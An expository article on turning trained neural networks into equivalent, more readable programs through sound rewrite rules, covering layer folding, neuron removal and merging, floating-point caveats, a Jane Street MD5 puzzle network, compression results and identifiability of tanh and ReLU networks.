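# Rewriting trained neural networks into equivalent, more readable programs

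## Networks as programs, and what it means to preserve their meaning

A trained neural network is a computer program whose constants nobody wrote by hand. Engineers choose its operations (multiply by a matrix, add a vector, replace negative numbers with zero), and an optimisation procedure then adjusts the constants, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. There may be billions of weights. After training, they stay fixed, and running the network is plain arithmetic. Anyone with the file can run it step by step and print every intermediate value, but the program is hard to understand because it consists almost entirely of unlabelled numbers.

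Many different programs compute the same function. Compilers rely on this when they swap a piece of code for a faster one with the same results, and computer algebra systems rely on it when they simplify a formula. One could try the same thing with a trained network, starting from the weights and working towards an equivalent program that a person can follow, by steps that each provably leave the outputs unchanged. The question here is how far such steps can get and whether the resulting program explains anything.

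### Computation graphs and the parts of a network

A computation graph represents a program as operations and the values that pass between them. In *Equivalence of Dataflow Graphs via Rewrite Rules Using a Graph-to-Sequence Neural Model* (Kommrusch, Barollet and Pouchet, 2020), each node is an operation or an input, each edge runs from the node that produces a value to a node that consumes it, and a single root node yields the result. The graph of a(b + c) has five nodes: three inputs, an addition and a multiplication. Deep learning software already works with such graphs. ONNX, a common file format for trained networks, uses them as an intermediate stage between the developer's source code and the instructions for a particular chip.

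Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, treat a network as a program in a purely functional language, where every operation only turns inputs into outputs. This makes rewriting manageable, because one part of the graph can be replaced with another that yields the same values without having to account for side effects.

Most of the nodes belong to layers. An affine layer, which engineers usually call linear, computes Wx + b, where x is the incoming vector, W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants called biases. Stacking affine layers alone adds no expressive power, as a worked example below shows, so designers put a non-linear function between them. The simplest is ReLU, ρ(x) = max(0, x), which acts on each number separately. A neuron consists of one row of W, the matching entry of b and one ReLU. A network of affine layers and ReLUs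 divides its input space into regions and computes a single affine function on each.

*Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) uses the function |x − y| as a continuous version of the logical operation XOR. A network with two neurons, ρ(x − y) + ρ(y − x), computes this function, so |x − y| is a readable equivalent of the network. At x = 0.2 and y = 0.9, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.7, and their sum is the distance between the two numbers.

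Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have a few more parts. They take text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) studies GPT-2-style models, in which each position starts with the sum of two vectors, one for its token and one for its place in the sequence. This running vector is called the residual stream. Every later component takes it as input and adds its output to it, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and all the components' outputs.

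Attention moves information between positions. For position i, an attention head scores each position s up to and including i by computing xᵢᵀQᵀK xₛ from the two residual vectors, where Q and K are learned matrices. It then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total (the softmax function), which gives positive weights that add up to one. The head returns the weighted average of V xₛ, where V is a third learned matrix. This operation is non-linear only because the weights depend on the input. After attention, a small feed-forward network, or MLP (affine layer, non-linear function, affine layer), processes each position separately.

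Layer normalisation keeps the numbers in a workable range. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation (with a small constant ε added under the root) and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

(x − mean(x)) / √(σ²(x) + ε) · γ + β

Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips LayerNorm's mean subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In both, the divisor depends on the whole vector, which complicates a lot of otherwise simple algebra. A final matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

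### Rewrite rules

A rewrite rule has a pattern, a replacement and a condition of use. The rule 1·x → x matches any multiplication by one and replaces it with the other factor. The rule x/x → 1 needs the condition that x is not zero. A rule is sound if both sides have the same value for every input that meets the condition, and a chain of sound steps is also sound.

Kommrusch and colleagues use the expression a(1b + 1c) as an example. Applying 1·x → x twice turns it into a(b + c), distributivity turns that into ab + ac, and commutativity turns that into ac + ab. Each step specifies a rule and where in the graph to apply it, so the list of steps is a proof of equivalence that a checker can replay in time roughly proportional to the size of the program. Kommrusch and colleagues could therefore use a neural network to guess the steps, since replaying them exposes any wrong guesses. The network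 found a correct chain of steps for 96% of 10,000 test pairs of linear algebra expressions. When the search finds no chain, the programs may differ, the search may have missed one, or the rules may be too weak to connect them. A rule set is complete if it can turn a program into every equivalent program, and *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) obtains completeness for ReLU networks from a many-valued logic.

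Soundness doesn't guarantee that rewriting ends, or determine where it ends. A rule system terminates if no chain of rewrites goes on forever. Kutsia's lecture slides, *Rewriting*, give u + v → v + u as an example of a rule that doesn't terminate, because it can swap the same two terms forever. An expression to which no rule applies is called a normal form.

The other property, confluence, means that whenever two choices of rule lead from one expression to different results, further rewriting can bring the results back together. Kutsia's example uses the rules for derivatives, with D for the derivative with respect to X. Suppose the system contains D(u + v) → D(u) + D(v) and D(X) → 1, and someone adds the rule u + 0 → u. Dropping the zero first in D(X + 0) gives D(X) and then 1. Splitting the sum first gives 1 + D(0), which can't be rewritten further because no rule covers D(0). Every rule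 is sound and both results are correct, but rewriting can't bring them together. Adding the rule D(0) → 0 restores confluence.

Termination and confluence together give every expression exactly one normal form. *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) explains that a normal form exists because rewriting eventually stops, and that two distinct ones would contradict confluence because neither could be rewritten further to reach a common expression. If the rules are also complete, we can test whether two programs are equivalent by reducing both as far as possible and checking whether the results are identical. Such a canonical form is hard to obtain for networks. Schlüter and colleagues translate ReLU networks into decision structures, which are related to decision trees, but cannot guarantee that equivalent networks produce the same structure. The usual remedy is to fix the order of the tests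 inside the structure, but this would typically make its size doubly exponential in the number of neurons.

### Folding two layers into one

The identity

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

turns two consecutive affine layers into one. It follows from the distributive and associative laws of matrix multiplication and holds for every x. Take a first layer with two outputs and a second layer with one:

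h₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ + 1
h₂ = x₂ − 1
y = 3h₁ − h₂ + 2

In matrix terms W₁ has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), b₁ is (1, −1), W₂ is the row (3, −1) and b₂ is 2. The product W₂W₁ is (3·1 − 1·0, 3·2 − 1·1) = (3, 5), and the new constant is 3·1 − 1·(−1) + 2 = 6. The folded layer is therefore

y = 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 6

For x = (1, 2), the original computes h = (6, 1) and then 18 − 1 + 2 = 19, and the folded layer gives 3 + 10 + 6 = 19. Folding reduces nine constants to three and removes the intermediate values h₁ and h₂.

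Folding the layers together is not valid if there is a ReLU between them. At x = (−1, 0), the first layer gives h = (0, −1), which the ReLU changes to (0, 0). The network then outputs 2, but the folded formula gives 3.

Folding layers together can also increase the number of weights. A layer that maps 1,000 numbers to 10, followed by one that maps 10 back to 1,000, has 20,000 weights in total, while the single matrix that replaces them has a million. The rewrite is still correct, but it hides the fact that everything passes through ten numbers, which a reader might have wanted to know.

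### Grades of equivalence

In the ReLU example, folding is still correct for every input where h₁ and h₂ are both non-negative, because the ReLU has no effect there. Similarly, for a single neuron, ρ(x + 1) = x + 1 holds exactly on the interval [0, 1], but at x = −2 the left side is 0 and the right side is −1. A claim of exact equivalence is therefore incomplete without a stated domain. Sometimes the domain is natural, as with image pixels, which are usually scaled to a fixed range, but an analyst may also choose a domain because the proof works there.

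Weaker standards than exactness are in use too. The table compares ρ(x + 1) with x + 1 under each.

| Standard | What it requires | ρ(x + 1) and x + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact equivalence on all inputs | the same output for every input | fails, e.g. at x = −2 |
| Exact equivalence on a limited domain | the same output for every input in the domain | holds on [0, 1] |
| ε-equivalence | outputs never more than ε apart on the domain | holds on [−1.1, 1] with ε = 0.1 |
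| Match accuracy | nothing for all inputs; it reports the share of sampled inputs with the same answer | about 95% for inputs spread evenly over [−1.1, 1] |

ε-equivalence, which Schlüter and colleagues call ε-similarity, is still a statement about every input in the domain and still needs a proof. It does not guarantee the same decisions. If a classifier's two best scores are 0.500 and 0.495, a change of 0.01 in either can reverse their order.

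Match accuracy is measured on a sample of inputs. Huang and colleagues count an input as a match when the extracted program and the original transformer predict the same token at every position the model was trained on, and they accept a program as faithful if at least 90% of inputs match. Palumbo and colleagues also require agreement only with high probability, because they regard agreement on every input as "much too strong in practice". (Their ε is the permitted probability of a mismatch, not the distance ε above.) If a thousand random inputs produce no mismatch, their method puts the true mismatch rate below about 0.4% at 95% confidence, but only for inputs from the same source as the sample. Agreement also depends on what counts as an answer. If the programs in the table only have to report whether their output is positive, they agree on every real number, although the difference between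 their outputs grows without limit as x falls.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Everything so far assumed real-number arithmetic. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after each operation, so familiar laws of arithmetic fail and the order of operations can change the result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In double precision with downward rounding, the result is 0 in this order, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. If the subtraction comes before the addition of 1, the result is 1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a short script added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results, though the true sum is zero.

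Floating-point arithmetic can also fail to preserve properties such as monotonicity. The SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases on the real numbers. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show that in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x.

Folding two layers regroups a long series of multiplications and additions, so the folded network's outputs will usually differ from the original's in their last digits. In a language model, differences that small can change the generated text. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models on the same prompts in two 16-bit number formats, always taking the highest-scoring token. Only the rounding differed between runs, yet the text changed on 49 to 100% of prompts, depending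 on the model and the benchmark. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares different configurations for running one 7-billion-parameter model and finds that over 90% of outputs diverged in a 16-bit format and 2.2% in 32-bit.

The underlying numerical errors are small. In one experiment, Du and colleagues found that the median gap between the two highest logits was about 0.00001 where the texts diverged and about 5.9 in prompts where they agreed. When two tokens are nearly tied, a small error can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text then depends on the changed token. Comparing generated text is therefore a poor way to test a rewritten transformer, and comparing logits at higher precision is likely to be better.

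Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, so a proof about the real-valued network may not apply to the deployed one. They designed these networks deliberately, and nothing suggests that ordinary training produces them, but the examples show that rounding cannot be guaranteed to make only a small difference in general. One could instead prove equivalence for the floating-point program itself, but the tools for that are weak. Manino and colleagues cite earlier work in which software verifiers could not prove two ways of multiplying matrices equivalent beyond arrays of 10 × 10 × 10. In most of the literature, exact equivalence is therefore a claim about real arithmetic.

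### Methods that change the function

Several better-known techniques also turn a network into something smaller or simpler, but they don't preserve its function. Pruning deletes weights or connections that seem to matter little. Distillation trains a second, usually smaller network to imitate the first. A surrogate model is a simple stand-in fitted to the network's behaviour. For instance, Palumbo and colleagues used decision trees to describe the second half of a small transformer that judges whether logical formulas are satisfiable. These techniques can all be useful, but their results need testing against the original network.

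Unlike approximate methods such as pruning, rewriting guarantees that the new network computes the same function as the original on the whole domain. Deleting a neuron is a rewrite if the neuron provably outputs zero on that domain, but it is pruning if the neuron was only near zero on a thousand test inputs. A single project may do both. Huang and colleagues first translate a transformer into a program in a small language, D-RASP, and prove the translation exact on the assumption that each layer normalisation can be replaced by a linear operation. They then prune, using trainable gates that balance closeness to the original model against the number of remaining connections. After pruning, match accuracy is the only evidence that the program still behaves like the model.

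"Decompiler" has a different meaning in computer security, where it refers to tools that take the machine code of a compiled network and recover its layers, connections and weights. Examples are the tool Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) present in *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* and its successor, which Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) present in *NeuroDeX*. These tools produce an unreadable network, which is the starting point for the work described here.

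### Correct and still unreadable

An exact translation of a network can still be too long to read. Huang and colleagues translate a transformer into a program that computes the same thing, with variables that refer to recognisable things such as tokens and positions. But the program is exponentially large, because it needs a separate variable for each route through the layers. They had to give up exactness to get programs short enough to read.

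A rewritten network should therefore be judged separately on correctness, complexity and legibility. Correctness has to be proved for a particular domain and kind of arithmetic. Complexity includes the computation needed to find and check the program, as well as the program's size. In the worst case, Schlüter and colleagues' method for deciding whether two ReLU networks are equivalent can take time exponential in the networks' size. Legibility has no agreed definition. Palumbo and colleagues call it subjective and dependent on the field of application, and leave it out of their formal axioms. Even a short program proved equivalent to the network may compute the same answers through different intermediate steps.

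## Removing, merging and bypassing neurons without changing the output

The simplest rewrites of a ReLU network change one neuron, or a few neurons in the same layer. The table lists these rewrites as local rules. In it, a neuron computes h = ρ(z), where z = w·x + b, and a neuron in the next layer multiplies h by the weight v. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam, 2020) combines several of these rules in an algorithm that works through a network layer by layer.

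| Rule | Side condition | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a dead node | every outgoing weight v is 0 | remove h |
| Fold in a constant node | w = 0 | remove h and add v·ρ(b) to the next neuron's bias |
| Bypass an identity node | z is a single earlier value g, with weight 1 and bias 0, and g ≥ 0 | connect g directly to whatever used h |
| Merge identical neurons | w₁ = w₂ and b₁ = b₂ | keep h₁, with outgoing weight v₁ + v₂ |
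| Merge proportional neurons | w₂ = c·w₁ and b₂ = c·b₁, with c > 0 | keep h₁, with outgoing weight v₁ + c·v₂ |
| Remove a stably inactive neuron | z ≤ 0 on the whole domain | replace h by 0 |
| Linearise a stably active neuron | z ≥ 0 on the whole domain | replace h by z |
| Absorb a dependent neuron | h and h₁, …, hₖ are stably active, and w = α₁w₁ + … + αₖwₖ | replace h by α₁h₁ + … + αₖhₖ + (b − α₁b₁ − … − αₖbₖ) |

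Merging preserves the output for every input. Proportional merging relies on the identity ρ(cz) = cρ(z) for positive c. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) use the same identity in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* to rescale trained networks without changing their function. The identity does not hold for negative c. For example, when c = −1 and z = 1, ρ(cz) is 0 but cρ(z) is −1.

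The last rule is easiest to see with numbers. On inputs between 0 and 1, the neurons h₁ = ρ(x₁ + 1), h₂ = ρ(x₂ + 2) and h₃ = ρ(x₁ + x₂ + 5) are all stably active, and h₃ = h₁ + h₂ + 2. If the next layer uses 4h₃, we can delete h₃, add 4 to the outgoing weights of h₁ and h₂, and add 8 to the next bias. (Anyone implementing this from the 2020 paper should follow its proof. The pseudocode has a plus sign where the proof subtracts the old biases, and would add 32 instead of 8.)

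A stably active neuron with no such dependence is harder to remove. It computes an affine function, so the next layer could compute the same thing from the neuron's own inputs, but this requires connections that skip a layer. In *Linearity-based neural network compression*, Dobler and Lemmerich (2025) compare the number of constants removed and added. Between two layers of 100 neurons, bypassing one neuron removes 201 constants and adds up to 10,000. All the bypassed neurons in a layer can share the new connections, but the network only gets smaller once there are at least 50 of them. If every neuron in a layer is stable, the whole layer can be merged into the next one using the matrix identity from the previous section. Serra and his co-authors don't expect that to happen in a trained network unless the domain is very small.

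*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gives a smaller replacement that needs no skipping connections. Suppose the incoming values g are all non-negative, and a group of stably active neurons affects K outputs through a combined matrix M, apart from constants. Let s be a vector such that s and every shifted row Mᵣ + s have only non-negative entries. Then ρ((Mᵣ + s)·g) − ρ(s·g) = Mᵣ·g, because neither ReLU's input is ever negative. The second term is the same for all outputs, so K + 1 neurons can replace the group, whatever its size.

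### Finding stable neurons with interval bounds

Whether two neurons have proportional weights is visible in the weights themselves. Stability also depends on which values can reach the neuron. The cheapest way to prove it is to pass intervals through the network instead of numbers:

1. Start with a lower and an upper bound for each input.
2. For the lower bound of z, multiply each positive weight by the lower bound of its input and each negative weight by the upper bound, then add the products and the bias. For the upper bound, do the opposite.
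3. If the upper bound is at most 0, the neuron is stably inactive. If the lower bound is at least 0, it is stably active. Otherwise the test is inconclusive.
4. Apply ReLU to both bounds and pass them to the next layer.

If x is in [0, 1] and the first layer computes h₁ = ρ(x) and h₂ = ρ(1 − x), both outputs lie in [0, 1]. A second-layer neuron with input h₁ + 2h₂ + 1 is then stably active, because its input lies between 1 and 4. A neuron with input h₁ − h₂ − 2 is stably inactive, because its input lies between −3 and −1. For a neuron with input h₁ + h₂ − 0.5, the method gives the range [−0.5, 1.5], so it cannot determine whether the neuron is stable.

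That third neuron is stable, since its input is always x + (1 − x) − 0.5 = 0.5. The interval method misses this because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent and so allows both to be 0 at once, which is impossible for any x. Rewriting helps because the two first-layer neurons are stably active and can be replaced with x and 1 − x, after which the third neuron's input simplifies to 0.5 by ordinary algebra.

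Loose bounds never make a rewrite incorrect, but they can leave removable neurons in place. Plate and colleagues found that the bounds typically grow exponentially with depth. They can be tightened by solving two small optimisation problems per neuron, which find the lowest and highest z while partly accounting for the links between neurons. Across 1,080 small trained networks, this roughly halved the width of the intervals, but the share of neurons proved stable rose by only 5.5 percentage points on average. Integer programming, which searches the on and off states of all neurons exactly, can determine whether each neuron is stable, but it takes much more computation.

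### A worked reduction

The following network has one input, restricted to [0, 1], and four neurons:

ρ(x + 1) − ρ(2x) + 3ρ(x) − ρ(x − 2)

1. *Remove a stably inactive neuron.* The value x − 2 lies between −2 and −1, so the last term is 0. This leaves ρ(x + 1) − ρ(2x) + 3ρ(x).
2. *Merge proportional neurons.* Since ρ(2x) = 2ρ(x), the outgoing weights combine to −2 + 3 = 1. This leaves ρ(x + 1) + ρ(x).
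3. *Linearise a stably active neuron.* The value x + 1 lies between 1 and 2, which gives x + 1 + ρ(x).
4. *Bypass an identity node.* The last neuron passes on x with weight 1 and bias 0, and x is never negative. The result is 2x + 1.

At x = 0.5 the original gives 1.5 − 1 + 1.5 − 0 = 2, and so does the formula. At x = −1 the original gives 0 and the formula gives −1. At x = 3 they give 6 and 7. The first step is valid for x ≤ 2, the second everywhere, the third for x ≥ −1 and the fourth for x ≥ 0. The two programs therefore agree everywhere on [0, 2], which is slightly larger than the domain we started with, and nowhere else.

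### The Jane Street network

The same few rules can simplify a very large network, at least up to a point. The trading firm Jane Street published a neural network as a puzzle, with all its weights, and asked what it did. The network took text as input and output 0 for almost everything, including the example supplied, "vegetable dog". The firm later described how one solver, a university student called Alex, worked it out.

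Alex saw at once that nobody had trained this network, because all its weights were whole numbers. It had about 2,500 linear layers, and the end was readable. The second-to-last layer held three copies of a 16-byte value v, shifted by a stored value x and by one unit either way. For each byte, the last layer computed

ρ(v − x − 1) − 2ρ(v − x) + ρ(v − x + 1)

which for whole numbers is 1 if v = x and 0 otherwise. A final bias of −15 meant that the output was 1 only if all 16 bytes matched. The rest of the network had to be some calculation that turned the text into v.

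Alex spent hours tracing subgraphs by hand but found nothing legible. He then converted the network into an integer program and ran a solver on it, which didn't finish, so he made the problem smaller. In about 1,500 layers, 80% of the nodes only passed a value on, and he combined each of them with its predecessor. Where all of a node's incoming weights were positive, he dropped the ReLU and connected the node's inputs straight to its successors. He also merged neurons with the same inputs, and repeated these steps many times. This cut the program from roughly 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish.

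Alex next computed interval bounds, which showed that many nodes had very narrow ranges, often just 0 to 1. He therefore switched to a SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The encoding used one variable for each value that each node could take, for a total of 200,000. The solver reduced this to 20,000 after a day of running but got no further.

Alex got further by reasoning that whoever made the puzzle would want a function that is hard to run backwards. The standard examples are hash functions, which turn a text into a fixed-length number. The layer widths also repeated in 32 identical periods of 48 layers, which looked like a hash function's repeated rounds. Alex fed some text into the network, computed several common hashes of the same text with separate programs, and found that only the MD5 hash matched the network's second-to-last layer.

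That is match accuracy on a handful of inputs, and it doesn't extend to all inputs, because the network doesn't compute MD5 for texts longer than 32 characters. Alex traced the fault to the first seven layers, which store the length of the text incorrectly. A length of 384 bits should be stored as the bytes 128, 1, 0, 0, but the network stored 384, 0, 0, 0. He found this by running an ordinary implementation of MD5, recording the successive values of each variable, and searching the network for groups of neurons with the same values. The names he could finally give to the neurons therefore came from the known algorithm and not from the reduced graph. The bug was an accident and didn't help solve the puzzle. The answer was a pair of English words whose MD5 hash equalled the stored value, and Alex found it by trying pairs from a long enough word list.

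Jane Street's account leaves out some conditions that the reductions need. Identity nodes can be combined only if the value passed on is non-negative, since ρ(−3) = 0, but the account justifies this step on the ground that all inputs and weights are integers. The value is automatically non-negative if it comes out of an earlier ReLU; otherwise, its sign depends on how the text is encoded. The bias must also be 0, or else non-negative and carried forward as a constant. If we dropped the ReLUs from the equality test above without checking the biases, we would get (v − x − 1) − 2(v − x) + (v − x + 1), which is 0 for every v and so can't detect equality.

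Positive weights alone are not enough to drop a ReLU either. The neuron ρ(a + b − 1) has two positive weights and computes the logical AND of a and b when both inputs are 0 or 1. Without its ReLU, it would return −1 when both are 0. Dobler and Lemmerich state the full condition that all incoming values, all weights and the bias must be non-negative. A negative bias is still harmless if the interval bounds show that z never falls below 0. To be merged, the two neurons need equal biases as well as equal incoming weights. Alex may have checked all this without mentioning it in the post. The identification of MD5 doesn't depend on these checks, because he compared the hashes with the original network, not the reduced one.

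### How far trained networks shrink

Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam tested exact reduction on networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each network took 784 pixel values between 0 and 1 as input and had two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 25, 50 or 100 neurons. Some training runs included ℓ1 regularisation, a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many of them towards zero. Each row of the table shows an average over 31 networks.

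| Neurons per hidden layer | ℓ1 penalty | Accuracy | Neurons proved stable | Neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | none | 96.68% | 0% | 0% |
| 25 | 0.0002 | 97.24% | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| 25 | 0.001 | 95.76% | 41.3% | 22% |
| 50 | none | 97.62% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.0002 | 97.81% | 26.6% | 15.1% |
| 50 | 0.001 | 96.05% | 69.3% | 29.4% |
| 100 | none | 98.00% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 98.14% | 29.4% | 14.9% |
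| 100 | 0.0005 | 97.14% | 77.5% | 30.8% |

Without the penalty, no neurons could be removed. A mild penalty improved accuracy and made 8 to 15% of the neurons removable. A penalty five times as strong raised that to 22 to 31% but reduced accuracy somewhat. Every neuron removed was stably inactive. In the most heavily penalised networks of width 100, about 93 of the 200 neurons were stably active, but the merging rule removed none of them.

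*Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) extended this to networks with five hidden layers of 100 neurons or two of 800. One input that switches a neuron on and another that switches it off are enough to prove it unstable, so the method first runs the training images through the network and rules out every neuron seen in both states. A single integer program then searches for inputs that put the remaining neurons into the state not yet seen. When no such input exists, those neurons are stable. The method removed about 20% of neurons and 40% of connections from MNIST networks trained with enough ℓ1 regularisation to increase stability but not enough to reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it removed up to 56% of connections. Without regularisation the reduction was again negligible. The experiments did not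 go beyond these sizes because most runs on larger MNIST networks exceeded a three-hour limit.

The search for counterexamples makes the result exact. On the training images alone, 32% of the neurons in the MNIST networks looked stable, but a few of these, about 1.2% by the paper's measure, changed state on the test images.

Dobler and Lemmerich applied the non-negativity condition to 61 networks, each trained on a different classification task and each with five hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons. Only 18 neurons had non-negative weights and a non-negative bias, and all 18 were in first layers, where the inputs can be negative, so the test didn't prove any neuron linear. This is expected, because a second-layer neuron in these networks has 64 incoming weights and a bias. If each sign were positive or negative with equal probability, all 65 would be non-negative in about one in 4 × 10¹⁹ neurons.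 The paper reports "lossless" compression to a quarter of the original size for most of its networks, but it uses "lossless" to mean unchanged accuracy, not exact equivalence, after bypassing neurons that were active on most of the sampled data.

*Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) uses other exact changes, such as reordering hidden channels and rescaling neighbouring layers together, to search for equivalent versions of a network that take up less storage. It finds "real but comparatively modest compression headroom".

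### Why hand-built networks shrink further

Networks with a single hidden layer of tanh neurons show the reason most clearly, because there the theory is complete. (Tanh is a smooth S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1.) With one input, such a network computes

f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₕ tanh(bₕx + cₕ)

Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, builds on a 1992 theorem by Sussmann, which says that a smaller equivalent network exists if and only if at least one of four conditions holds:

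- a neuron has outgoing weight 0,
- a neuron has incoming weight 0, which makes it a constant,
- two neurons have the same incoming weight and bias, or
- two neurons have incoming weights and biases that are exact negatives of each other.

The fourth condition works because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). For example, 2 tanh(x + 1) + 3 tanh(−x − 1) + 5 tanh(2) reduces to −tanh(x + 1) plus a constant. Farrugia-Roberts gives an algorithm that sorts the neurons by incoming weight and bias, merges what it can and always reaches the smallest equivalent network, in time proportional to h log h for h neurons. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) explains that once none of the four conditions holds, the only equivalent networks of the same size come from reordering neurons or flipping their signs, neither of which makes the program shorter.

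Optimal reduction therefore takes little compute for these networks, but they can almost never be reduced. All four conditions are exact equalities between real numbers, and weights drawn at random from a continuous range satisfy any of them with probability zero. Farrugia-Roberts notes that training, which isn't a random draw, might favour weights that satisfy them, but the paper is theoretical and includes no measurements of trained networks. Requiring the same output on only part of the domain doesn't allow more reductions, because tanh is analytic, so two of these networks that agree on any interval, however short, agree everywhere.

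ReLU networks also allow the removal of stably inactive neurons, those for which the largest value of z on the domain is below 0. Training can produce such neurons without hitting any exact value, because an inequality that holds with some margin still holds after small changes in the weights. Merging ReLU neurons again requires equalities, which fits the finding that all the removals in the 2020 experiments were of inactive neurons. The exception is a layer with more stably active neurons than inputs, where some weight vectors must be linearly dependent. This could not occur in those experiments, because no layer was wider than the one before it.

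Exact equalities are common in hand-built networks. The designer of the Jane Street network used whole-number weights and repeated the same small circuits many times, which produced many exact duplicates. A strictly layered format also requires an identity node in every layer that a value passes through before it is used. Values limited to 0 and 1 keep the interval bounds tight even thousands of layers deep. Most of the 2 million nodes were there because the designer had to write MD5 in this format. The local rules removed those nodes but could not simplify MD5 itself.

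Trained networks often instead have neurons that are almost always off or almost proportional to each other, and removing or merging these changes the output. In *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) first delete neurons that the bounds prove inactive, which leaves the output unchanged. Then they take neurons that are off for at least 90% of sampled inputs, lower their biases until they are off for the whole sample, delete them, and correct the next layer's biases for the average error. They also merge neurons whose outputs are nearly proportional. On networks with five layers of 25 neurons, trained to imitate a function of two variables, the complete procedure cut the average number of linear regions from 6,717 to 5,670 and raised the mean error from 0.023 to 0.101. The error from any one such step is easy to write down. According to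 *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, wrongly treating a neuron with pre-activation z and outgoing weight v as always active changes the output by −v·ρ(−z), which is zero wherever the neuron is active and grows in proportion to how far z falls below zero.

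## Rule systems that reach every equivalent network

The local rules removed at most about a third of the neurons in the trained networks that Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam tested, and often none. Those networks may have no simpler equivalent, or the rules may be too weak to reach one. A complete set of rules can turn any network into any equivalent network in a finite number of steps, so using one would exclude the second explanation.

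Mathematicians usually treat this as a question of identifiability, meaning how far a function determines the network that computes it. If any two networks that compute the same function differ only by changes from a known list, and those changes never alter the function, then the list is a complete set of rules.

### Tanh networks

For tanh networks with one hidden layer, if none of Sussmann's four conditions holds, the list of rules contains only reordering the neurons and flipping the signs of a neuron's bias and all its weights. Charles Fefferman proved the same for deep networks, but only under restrictive conditions, such as requiring every neuron to connect to the whole next layer and every bias to be nonzero. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, dropped Fefferman's conditions and allowed any wiring without loops, including connections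 that skip layers.

Their method starts from identities of the form

α₁φ(β₁t + γ₁) + … + αₖφ(βₖt + γₖ) = constant

for an activation function φ. Each identity is a rewrite rule, since it expresses one neuron through others that receive the same signal t. Sussmann had shown that tanh has only two kinds, the trivial φ(z) − φ(z) = 0 and φ(z) + φ(−z) = 0, which gives the sign flips. Vlačić and Bölcskei prove that such single-layer rules are complete exactly when every network that outputs zero for all inputs can shrink to nothing by means of them.

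With one input and one hidden layer, the test is easy if t can be complex. The function tanh(ωt + θ) becomes infinite at the points t = (−θ + iπ(k + ½))/ω, for every integer k. If a sum of such terms is zero everywhere, other terms must cancel each of these infinities. Among the terms whose infinities lie on the same vertical line, the one with the largest |ω| has infinities closest to the real axis, so only a term with the same |ω| can cancel the nearest of them. The two neurons then have either the same weight and bias or exactly negated ones, so the rules would already have merged them. In deeper networks, new infinities cluster around those of earlier layers, and a longer argument of the same kind works.

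A hidden layer of three tanh neurons therefore has at most 3! · 2³ = 48 equivalent versions of the same size, all equally hard to read. We can choose a canonical one by making each neuron's first non-zero incoming weight positive and sorting the neurons by their weights. If none of the merging rules applies, no simpler tanh network computes the same function, whatever its depth or wiring, so a more readable equivalent would have to use other operations.

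### Why ReLU networks need rules that span layers

ReLU networks have more freedom. Besides reordering, they allow the rescaling described in the previous section. There are other single-layer identities too, such as

ρ(2x) = ρ(2x − 1) − ρ(1 − 2x) + ρ(−2x) + 1,

which replaces one neuron with three. All these changes leave the number of hidden layers as it was. They therefore cannot turn ρ(1 − ρ(1 − x)), which has two hidden layers, into ρ(x) − ρ(x − 1), which has one. Yet both networks compute the same function, which returns x between 0 and 1 and cuts it off outside that range:

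| x | ρ(1 − x) | ρ(1 − ρ(1 − x)) | ρ(x) − ρ(x − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | ρ(−1) = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | ρ(0.5) = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | ρ(1) = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

The table has one input from each of the function's three linear pieces. The proof is that 1 − ρ(1 − x) is the smaller of 1 and x, and the outer ReLU then replaces negative values with 0.

If x is in [0, 1], the local rules of the previous section are enough, because 1 − x is never negative and x − 1 is never positive, so both networks reduce to x. On a wider domain such as [−1, 3], the inner ReLU switches off for some inputs, and a rule has to change several layers at once.

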